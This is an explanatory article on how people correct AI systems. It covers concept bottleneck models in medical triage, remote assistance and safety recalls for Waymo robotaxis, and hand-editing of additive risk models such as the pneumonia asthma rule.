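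The most uncertain concept isn't always the most important one. Suppose the triage reader computes probabilities and rounds them to marks. For the low-oxygen patient, it puts asthma at 45% and consolidation at 35%, so both marks are 0. Asthma is the more uncertain finding. But if the patient does have asthma, p falls from 0.142 to 0.063, and the system sends the patient home either way. If consolidation is present, p rises to 0.426 and the decision changes. An alternative rule multiplies each possible change in p by the probability that it will happen:

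- Asthma: 0.45 × (0.142 − 0.063) ≈ 0.04
- Consolidation: 0.35 × (0.426 − 0.142) ≈ 0.10

By this rule, the clinician should look for consolidation first. Shin and colleagues tested a version with a more elaborate measure of change. On images of skin disease, their version did best among the rules that don't require knowing the true concepts in advance, although it improved on random order by less than it did on the birds. The model must recompute its answer about twice per concept, which normally costs far less than a specialist's time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that a large expected change need not be towards the right answer.

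People can also make more corrections in some cases than in others. For the same total number of corrections, Shin and colleagues got better results when difficult images could receive more of them than when every image received the same number. A hospital with a batch of X-rays could do the same, provided no patient has to wait too long.

Researchers still use these rules. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of errors in concept labels, compares ordering concepts at random, by uncertainty and by a measure of how much each one contributes to the answer.

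### Updating related findings

In a standard bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves all the others unchanged, even closely related ones. Suppose a patient's oxygen reading is missing. The reader estimates a 40% probability of low oxygen from the rest of the chart, so it marks low oxygen as 0. It also misses consolidation. When the radiologist corrects the consolidation mark, low oxygen stays at 0 and p rises to 0.182, still below the threshold.

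But consolidation makes low oxygen more likely. If past records show a 60% probability of low oxygen in similar patients with consolidation, the second mark should also change to 1, and p becomes 0.426.

Singhi and colleagues call this concept realignment. After each correction, a small additional network uses the whole list of concepts to re-estimate only those the operator has not corrected. The network learns how concepts are related from simulated corrections, and developers can add it to a finished model. The revised list also determines which concept to ask about next. On the birds, the model reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections with realignment and about 24 without it.

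The drawback is that realignment changes findings nobody has checked. In the example, the system admits the patient partly because of a low oxygen level that no one measured. The inference is reasonable, but the clinician should be able to see that the second mark has moved, and measuring the patient's oxygen would be better still.

### Training a model to use corrections

Developers normally train a bottleneck model without corrections, yet expect its predictions to improve when operators make them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead simulate corrections while training their model, IntCEM. The model represents each concept by two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent, and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. If an operator enters "present", the model uses only the first list.

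In each training step, a program sets a random selection of concepts, on average a quarter of them, to their true values. It then corrects several more, one at a time. The model gives an answer before and after this series, and the penalty for a mistake afterwards is multiplied by 1.1 for each correction, or by about 1.6 after five. The model also learns to choose which concept to have corrected next by imitating a procedure that is given the right answer and always picks the correction that would raise that answer's probability most.

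On photographs of birds and celebrities, correcting about a quarter of the concepts in random order raised accuracy by about 10%. Without corrections, the best IntCEM was about one point less accurate on birds than a similar model trained in the usual way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes the model more responsive to any correction, including a malicious one. A hospital using such a model would have more reason to control who can enter corrections.

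### Correcting a network that has no bottleneck

Labelling concepts in every training image is expensive, and many networks already exist without such labels. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished end-to-end network and a small set of images with concept labels. Their method works on the network's activations z, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes for an image:

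1. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from z.
2. When a person enters a concept value, a program searches for new activations z' that bring the probe's prediction close to that value while staying as close as possible to z.
3. The remaining layers compute a new answer from z'.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a layer has only two activations, z = (0.2, 0.9), and the probe computes the logit for consolidation as 2 × z₁ − z₂. The result is −0.5, or a probability of 38%. A radiologist enters "present", and the program sets a target logit of 2.5, or 92%. The smallest change that reaches this target moves z in proportion to the probe's weights, 2 and −1. This gives z' = (1.4, 0.3), and 2 × 1.4 − 0.3 = 2.5. The radiologist only has to judge the X-ray, and the program calculates how to change the unnamed activations.

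Such an edit helps only if the later layers use the information that the probe reads. Laguna and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with 13 concepts taken from radiologists' reports. Entering true concept values did not improve the original network's answers. After they fine-tuned the later layers on simulated corrections, corrections helped, and the network did better with them than a concept bottleneck model did. Before any correction, the fine-tuned network also had the highest AUC, at 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

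### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Leakage is information about the final answer that a concept's numerical value carries beyond the concept's stated meaning. It can arise when g passes on scores between 0 and 1. Joint training makes leakage more likely because g can improve the final answer by encoding extra information in the scores.

Suppose the triage system works with scores instead of marks, and its developers trained the reader and the risk model jointly. Fluid around the lung makes a severe course more likely, but it isn't one of the four findings. During training, the reader has come to raise the consolidation score slightly whenever such fluid is visible. For a patient with low oxygen and fluid around the lung but no consolidation, the score is 0.4:

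logit p = −3 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 1 = −1.2, so p = 0.231

Suppose 23% of such patients do fall seriously ill. The estimate is right, and the system admits the patient. A radiologist then checks the score, correctly sees no consolidation and enters 0. Because the score was the only input that reflected the fluid, the estimate drops to 0.142 and the system sends the patient home.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this kind of leakage, but this patient's estimate would be 0.142 from the start. Shin and colleagues found the same trade-off on skin images. Rounding increased the error before any corrections, but the difference shrank quickly when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. Adding fluid around the lung as a fifth finding would address the cause, but only if somebody has noticed that it is missing.

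Accurate corrections have also made answers worse in experiments. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept errors little weight, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. On skin images, Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the error of every sequentially or jointly trained model, whichever concepts they corrected first. They suggest leakage as a possible cause, but their experiment doesn't rule out others, such as a poor match between the true values and the scores the model was trained on.

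Leakage can also remain after a correction. An IntCEM computes the list of numbers for "absent" from the image too, so the list could still contain information about the fluid after the radiologist corrects the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEMs than in ordinary bottleneck models and suggest that it may be a healthy by-product of richer concepts. That is plausible for accuracy, but an operator who has checked every concept in such a model still doesn't know everything its answer depends on.

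Entering 0 for something that isn't visible causes a simpler kind of error. Shin and colleagues used bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and set the attributes of hidden body parts to "absent". As they changed more attributes, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Operators therefore need a way to leave a finding open when they can't judge it.

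### What happened when people made the corrections

In the experiments so far, a program took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so none came from misjudging a finding or from changing a value just to see what would happen. In a preprint, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first studies in which people worked on a task with a concept bottleneck model.

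In the first study, twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model, which was right on seven of the ten images, showed its answer and its concepts. Each concept had a slider, and moving it updated the answer immediately. Seven clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. They got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), compared with 39 of 50 (78.0%) for the five who changed nothing (p = 0.46).

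A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the clinicians chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed anyway. Many of the 93 changes were probably not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classify 48 as error corrections, in which a clinician moved a concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. The other 45 were repeated or intermediate changes, which suggests the clinicians were exploring how the model reacted. Only 14 of the 93 changed the model's answer.

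Furby and colleagues also report that, among clinicians who made corrections, agreement with the model rose by almost 13 percentage points afterwards, which they interpret as increased trust. But the higher figure counts a diagnosis as agreement if it matched any of the model's answers, so it could not be lower than the initial figure. Agreement with the model's final answer was 65.6%, the same as with its first answer.

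In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves in 14 of the games. Some players saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the concepts, such as the total of their cards, and 52 of these players could correct them. Half of the groups had a weaker model, trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens.

Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggestion. The rates were 91.0% against 84.6% with the accurate model and 81.4% against 78.1% with the weaker one (p = 0.042). This evidence isn't strong, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Only 23 of the 52 players made corrections, and their moves were not significantly better than those of players who had the sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195).

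The preprint gives the two blackjack models' accuracy as 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the shares of concepts they got right. Their suggested moves were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. Players with the weaker model followed it 74.6% of the time, about 7 points below the accuracy of its moves, not 22 as the preprint implies.

In the table of players' accuracy, the labels for those who made corrections and those who didn't seem to be swapped. The table lists 83.3% overall for players who made corrections, although every subgroup of these players scored at least 83.4%. The correct figure is probably 84.7%, which would also fit the slight trend in favour of corrections reported in the text. The overall rows for the two models are probably copying errors, because they repeat the results of players who saw no concepts.

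Furby and colleagues also examined how the models' answers changed when people changed the concepts. In the skin study and with the weaker blackjack model, people's changes generally kept the concepts as accurate as before or made them more accurate, but only the weaker blackjack model's answers improved consistently. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models use the concepts differently from how people do.

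The result for the skin images may have a simpler explanation. The images come from the same collection that Shin and colleagues used, and in that study correcting every concept perfectly still left an error of about 29%, compared with zero for the birds. If a complete set of true findings isn't enough to determine the diagnosis, a clinician's corrections can't be expected to determine it either.

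Corrections by people have worked elsewhere. Furby and colleagues cite a text recommender, inspired by concept bottleneck models, whose accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited the concepts behind their recommendations. People know their own interests but can't easily name the documents they would want, so correcting the concepts is a sensible way for them to contribute. A dermatologist, by contrast, can probably recognise a melanoma about as easily as judge the individual features of a lesion, and so gains little from correcting those features in the model.

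Koh and colleagues had expected corrections to be useful where concepts are easier to identify than the answer, as with a bird's wing colour and its species. Blackjack with the weaker model fits that description, because any player can add up the cards but fewer know the best move, and the model sometimes misread the cards. In one of the two groups that had sliders with this model, players who made corrections chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. In the other group, it was 86.6% compared with 83.5%. The groups were small and the players chose whether to correct, so these differences only suggest that such tasks are worth testing properly.

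## Remote helpers and fleet-wide fixes for driverless cars

Most people can see at a glance whether a school bus's red lights are flashing, and companies that run driverless cars rely on this kind of ability. When the driving software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to an employee hundreds of miles away. The answer affects only that car at that moment, much as a radiologist's correction affects only one patient's finding, although here the software determines when a person is consulted. The companies can also make lasting changes to the software that drives the whole fleet, or to where and in what conditions the cars may drive. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, has used all of these methods, and regulators' records show some of the results.

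### How a request for remote assistance works

The industry distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written on behalf of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, explains that a remote assistant only provides information or advice. The automated driving system, the software that drives the vehicle, determines whether and how it can safely act on that advice.

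Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey of February 2026 describes what happens when one of its cars needs help:

1. The software meets an ambiguous scene and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. The request goes to an available agent with a certificate for that type of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. Others are harder, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
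3. The software continues to drive and to reassess the scene while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
4. If the question is still open, the agent sends an answer. On average this takes a matter of seconds from the request.
5. The software uses the advice or rejects it, and the agent becomes available to another car.

Waymo gives an example of the last step. An agent suggested a route, but the software detected a cyclist about to cross it, so the car waited until the road was clear.

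Agents don't watch the cars between requests, so a small staff can support a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

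A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. Delays of that length would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, but they matter much less to someone answering a question about a stationary car, because looking at the picture and choosing an answer takes far longer than sending it. The scene can change while the person is deciding, so the software has to check the answer against what its sensors currently detect.

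### What four companies allow their remote staff to do

Markey put the same questions to seven companies, and their replies show that "remote assistance" covers quite different powers.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A specialist team can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had done so only in training |
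| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice when it requests help | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, move the car slightly forwards or backwards, and restart its systems | Possible as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

A remote helper who answers a question supplies a single finding, while one who suggests a path replaces part of the car's plan. Direct control is an override because the helper takes over the driving. Tesla permits it so that a car stuck in a bad position doesn't have to wait for someone to come and move it, but only after staff have tried everything else. Tesla wrote in one part of its letter that staff can take control at 2 mph or less, and in another that they can do so only when the car is stationary.

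Aurora's security argument for leaving out direct control is that if nobody at the company can steer or brake a truck remotely, an intruder in the company's systems can't either. When a truck requests help and no one answers, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but someone may then have to travel to the truck.

At May Mobility, staff can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The software still has to validate the choice and can reject, adjust or delay it. Even so, a mistaken approval may remove a limit, so it could be more serious than a mistaken answer about whether the cabin is clean.

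All of this comes from the companies themselves. Waymo also reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best-practice document. Such an audit can establish that staff are properly trained and don't drive the cars, but it can't guarantee that every answer they give is right.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The weather was clear and it was light out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

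The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind it followed. In total, the Waymo car and five non-Waymo vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

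The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 3 March, gives no probable cause. It doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, how the software used the answer, or what the car would have done if nobody had replied.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility that the agent had no American driving licence or that a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus already had its signals on when the car stopped, and its arms were still out when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference.

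The report has better support for its claim that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances about bad advice. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more cautiously that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths based on real-time conditions. The Austin case shows that software able to reject advice can still accept a wrong answer, though the cyclist example suggests that the check sometimes works.

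A path that leads into a cyclist conflicts with what the sensors have detected, but a wrong answer about a bus's signals may not, particularly if the software requested help because its own reading of the signals was uncertain. Waymo could reply, as it did about earlier school-bus incidents, that the car could still avoid people and other vehicles while passing the bus. That protection is valuable, but drivers have to wait for a loading bus even when the road looks clear, because a child may step out suddenly.

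A system could treat an agent's answer as strong evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the software estimates a 70% probability that the signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. A "No" then multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.98:

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.048, which corresponds to a probability of about 4.5%

If the company considers illegally passing a loading bus 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability that the bus is loading is at least 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. So the car should keep waiting despite the first agent's "No". A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to about 0.1%, and the car could go, provided the two agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. If the software replaced its estimate with the first answer, the car would go at once.

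Waymo's letter doesn't detail how its software weighs an agent's answer, so we can't use the calculation to diagnose what went wrong in Austin. The calculation does show that people can make a correction safer without making the agents more accurate. They can change how certain the system must be before it acts on an answer, and require more certainty when a mistake could injure a child.

### How often remote staff intervene

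One wrong answer doesn't show how common wrong answers are. Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changes the driving plan. Markey's office reports that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) declined to say.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding the software's performance, because the software resolves most of them itself. It did say that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers.

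The objection about comparisons has some merit, because a check for litter in the cabin and a question about a school bus could each count as one session, although only the second bears on road safety. But companies could address this by publishing separate figures for each type of request, along with their definitions.

Waymo's staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how many requests agents answer per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly trips. If each request took ten seconds, agents could answer up to about ten per trip. The actual number could be far less than one if agents spend most of their time waiting.

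Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. The company attributes the drop to software that got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. It didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether its vehicles need less help overall. Motional also says that paths reviewed by its staff can become training data, so a correction for one vehicle can later contribute to a lasting change for all of them.

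Judging the assurance about bad advice would require knowing what share of agents' answers are wrong and what share of those wrong answers the software rejects, which even a complete count of interventions would not show. Waymo probably has at least some of this information, because it measures agents' correctness and immediately withdraws their certification for mistakes. Markey also asked about crashes, disengagements and near misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo declined to answer that in a public letter, while Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss.

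### The school-bus recall of December 2025

Before the January incident, Waymo had already changed its software to address a fault involving school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault. Manufacturers use recall reports to formally notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, of safety defects. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns the fleet and had already installed the new software.

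The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

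Engineers call this entanglement, meaning that the effect of changing one part of a system depends on another part. The feature that caused the cars to move off had not changed, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem. Waymo would have had to test the new predictions together with the old feature, in front of a stopped school bus.

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault was on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular release. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, so that keeping out of other vehicles' way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall report, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

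Doubts about the remedy arose before Waymo filed that report. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools during pickup and drop-off times.

In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating in Austin during school pick-up times, or planned to, and separately whether it had developed an appropriate software fix. If Waymo had stopped operating at those times, the car would not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on 12 January, and the agent's wrong answer could not have affected it. A software fix could prevent such an incident only if it covered whatever went wrong that morning.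 But a halt would have left people without rides when many of them travel to work.

### Restricting where the cars may drive

Waymo restricted operations after an incident in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, and the car slowed but drove on. The Next Web (2026) reports that no one was hurt.

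On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding there was higher. All 3,791 affected vehicles received these restrictions, but the restrictions did not change how a car responds to a flooded lane. If water collects on a road they don't cover, a car may still behave as it did in San Antonio. In its reply to the recall filing, NHTSA therefore treated the restrictions as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo was still developing that remedy when it filed its report in May.

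Waymo used restrictions and new software together after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps in six events, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

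Waymo could keep its cars off the freeways before it knew the causes. When it first filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on 17 June, the restrictions were in force and the report described the software remedy in one sentence. The version filed on 2 July reports that Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of pre-planned zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The remedy thus combined changes to software and operations with more scope for correcting individual cases. If such incidents had fallen afterwards, it would have been hard to tell which part was responsible.

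Waymo attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These causes would call for different repairs, and the public filing doesn't show which applied to which cars.

The freeway problem returned in November. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The report doesn't date the incidents behind the ban, so we can't tell from them how well the June software worked.

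On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. This second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

| Problem | Restriction on where or when cars drive | Change to the software |
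|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, 2025 | None in the recall report | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Weather controls and map changes, same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | Freeway driving restricted, resumed from 25 June | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No freeway driving in the United States | Still in development on 20 November |
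| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | None reported | Completed 6 November 2026 |

The table suggests that a company might begin with a restriction because it is faster than a software fix. Waymo introduced the flood restrictions within a day, whereas the school-bus software reached the last car eight weeks after the first known incident. A ban on all freeway driving also works whichever component is at fault. Narrower restrictions depend on knowing in advance where the danger will be. A planned construction site can go on a map, but a lane closed at short notice may not get onto the map in time.

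New software can improve a car's behaviour wherever it drives and lets the company restore the service. It can also introduce faults, as the August 2025 release did. The more cautious approach is to keep a restriction in place until there is good evidence that the new software works, but passengers lose part of the service in the meantime.

### Did the school-bus remedy work?

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), also a Reuters report, says the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will look for the causes of incidents after the remedy. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after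 the remedy date.

This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the software had no effect. About eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the completion of the update, compared with nearly a year between the update and the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 before the remedy was complete and 60 afterwards. Most would have come after the remedy, but the rate would have fallen by 70%, from five a week to about 1.5 a week over some 40 weeks of school. If the split had been 5 before and 95 after, the weekly rate would have risen almost fourfold.

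The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, but these figures can't provide the comparison either, because Austin had already reached 19 by November 2025. A proper comparison would also have to account for changes in how many miles the cars drove near school buses.

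Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if correct, but not every incident leads to a citation. The event of 22 September 2025, which Waymo later identified as the first caused by the fault, did not. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

Some of the incidents after the remedy could be the original fault recurring, and others could involve a wrong answer from a remote agent, as on 12 January. Preventing agents' mistakes might require a clearer question, a better view of the scene or a stricter rule for acting on the answer. The recall report lists none of these as part of the remedy.

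## Editing the rules inside a transparent component

Some models are simple enough that an editor can read a rule before changing it and calculate how the change will affect each prediction. The triage system's risk model is one of them. Its weight for asthma is a single number, −0.9, which a clinician can see, question and replace. By contrast, Waymo had to write and install new software to change how its cars treat a stopped school bus, and outsiders can't read the new rule.

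### How an additive model works

A generalized additive model is just as readable for inputs such as age or temperature, whose effect may rise, level off or fall:

logit p = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve showing how much an input adds to the logit. In the triage model, each curve has only two values, such as 0 and 1.5 for consolidation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted a fuller model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Its age curve is roughly −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for patients 85 or over. The difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and people can read each term as a heat map.

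One common version is the explainable boosting machine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how it learns. Training starts with the same prediction for every case. The program then fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one input, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next input. It may go through all the inputs thousands of times. Because each of these trees uses only one input, the program can add up all the trees for that input into a single curve.

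### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. As Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

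The rule was accurate about past patients but dangerous as a guide to admission. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk would deprive them of the care that had kept their risk low. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore preferred logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it in a weight they could change.

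When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later, their additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. They could see this pattern in a graph and either remove it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with the care they usually receive, but a hospital deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

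In the triage model, take a patient with low oxygen, confusion and asthma:

- With the asthma term: logit p = −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 = −1.9, so p = 0.130
- Without it: logit p = −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1.0, so p = 0.269

The new estimate is above the threshold of 0.20, so the system admits the patient. Unlike a change to the constant, this edit leaves predictions for patients without asthma unchanged.

Removing a term has a slightly different effect in Caruana and colleagues' models, where each curve averages zero across the training patients. Suppose 10% of triage patients have asthma. The same model would then have a constant of −3.09 and an asthma term of −0.81 for patients with asthma and +0.09 for everyone else. Deleting the term gives this patient a logit of −1.09 and a predicted risk of 0.252, and slightly lowers the predicted risk for patients without asthma. The average logit across all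 patients stays the same, so an editor can delete a term without readjusting the constant.

### An editing session in GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models in a web browser. They used it with a physician on the same pneumonia data. One of their edits went as follows:

1. They loaded the trained model and 5,000 patient records, and opened the age curve. Predicted risk rose with age but plunged after 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger.
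2. They selected the part of the curve above 100. The program offers tools to drag a selection up or down, draw a straight line across it, flatten it, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero.
3. They flattened it to the level of slightly younger patients, because they had no good evidence that people over 100 were at lower risk.
4. They checked the error rates. Accuracy fell by only 0.0004 across all patients. Among the 28 patients whom the edit affected, the model now wrongly classed two more survivors as deaths.
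5. They looked at who these patients were. A panel that compares the selected patients with everyone else showed that a disproportionate number were women.

Users can then save the edit with a note explaining why they made it. The program keeps every version, so users can undo an edit or return to an earlier model, but they must review all edits before saving the final model.

The tool that makes a curve rise steadily alters the curve as little as possible. Suppose four neighbouring age groups of equal size have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The tool replaces the middle two with their average, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If the second group had three times as many patients as the third, both would get 0.45, because the tool gives more weight to larger groups.

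Wang and colleagues also edited a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis. The model's curve for breathing rate fluctuated at rates above the normal range. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need sepsis treatment. The physician preferred a steadily rising curve that kept the plateau.

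The physician's decision to keep a jump in the curve for systolic blood pressure is harder to defend. The jump occurred at very high readings, most of which were probably measurement errors, and the physician kept it because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. The decision threshold is the usual place to weigh those harms, and building them into the curve overstates the risk for these children. Keeping the jump does limit the extra false alarms to children with suspicious readings, whereas a lower threshold would increase them for everyone. But the system could instead ask a nurse to take the blood pressure again.

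### What users did and what the researchers measured

Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer for about an hour each on a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program an average of 7.00 for enjoyment, 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding. They were volunteers who already built additive models at work, so these ratings don't show how easily a doctor or loan officer could use the program alone.

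Their disagreements are more informative than the ratings. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the score anyway. One wanted the curve to fall steadily and thought other inputs covered experience, and the other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. Recording the reason for each edit would at least show whether a colleague should check it against data or discuss it as a question of policy.

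Some participants already had to edit models at work, because lenders must explain refusals to applicants and a strange curve in the model makes the explanation strange too. Another participant was wary of hand editing and considered it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Retraining may be less objective than it sounds, because someone still has to decide what pattern to expect and when to stop.

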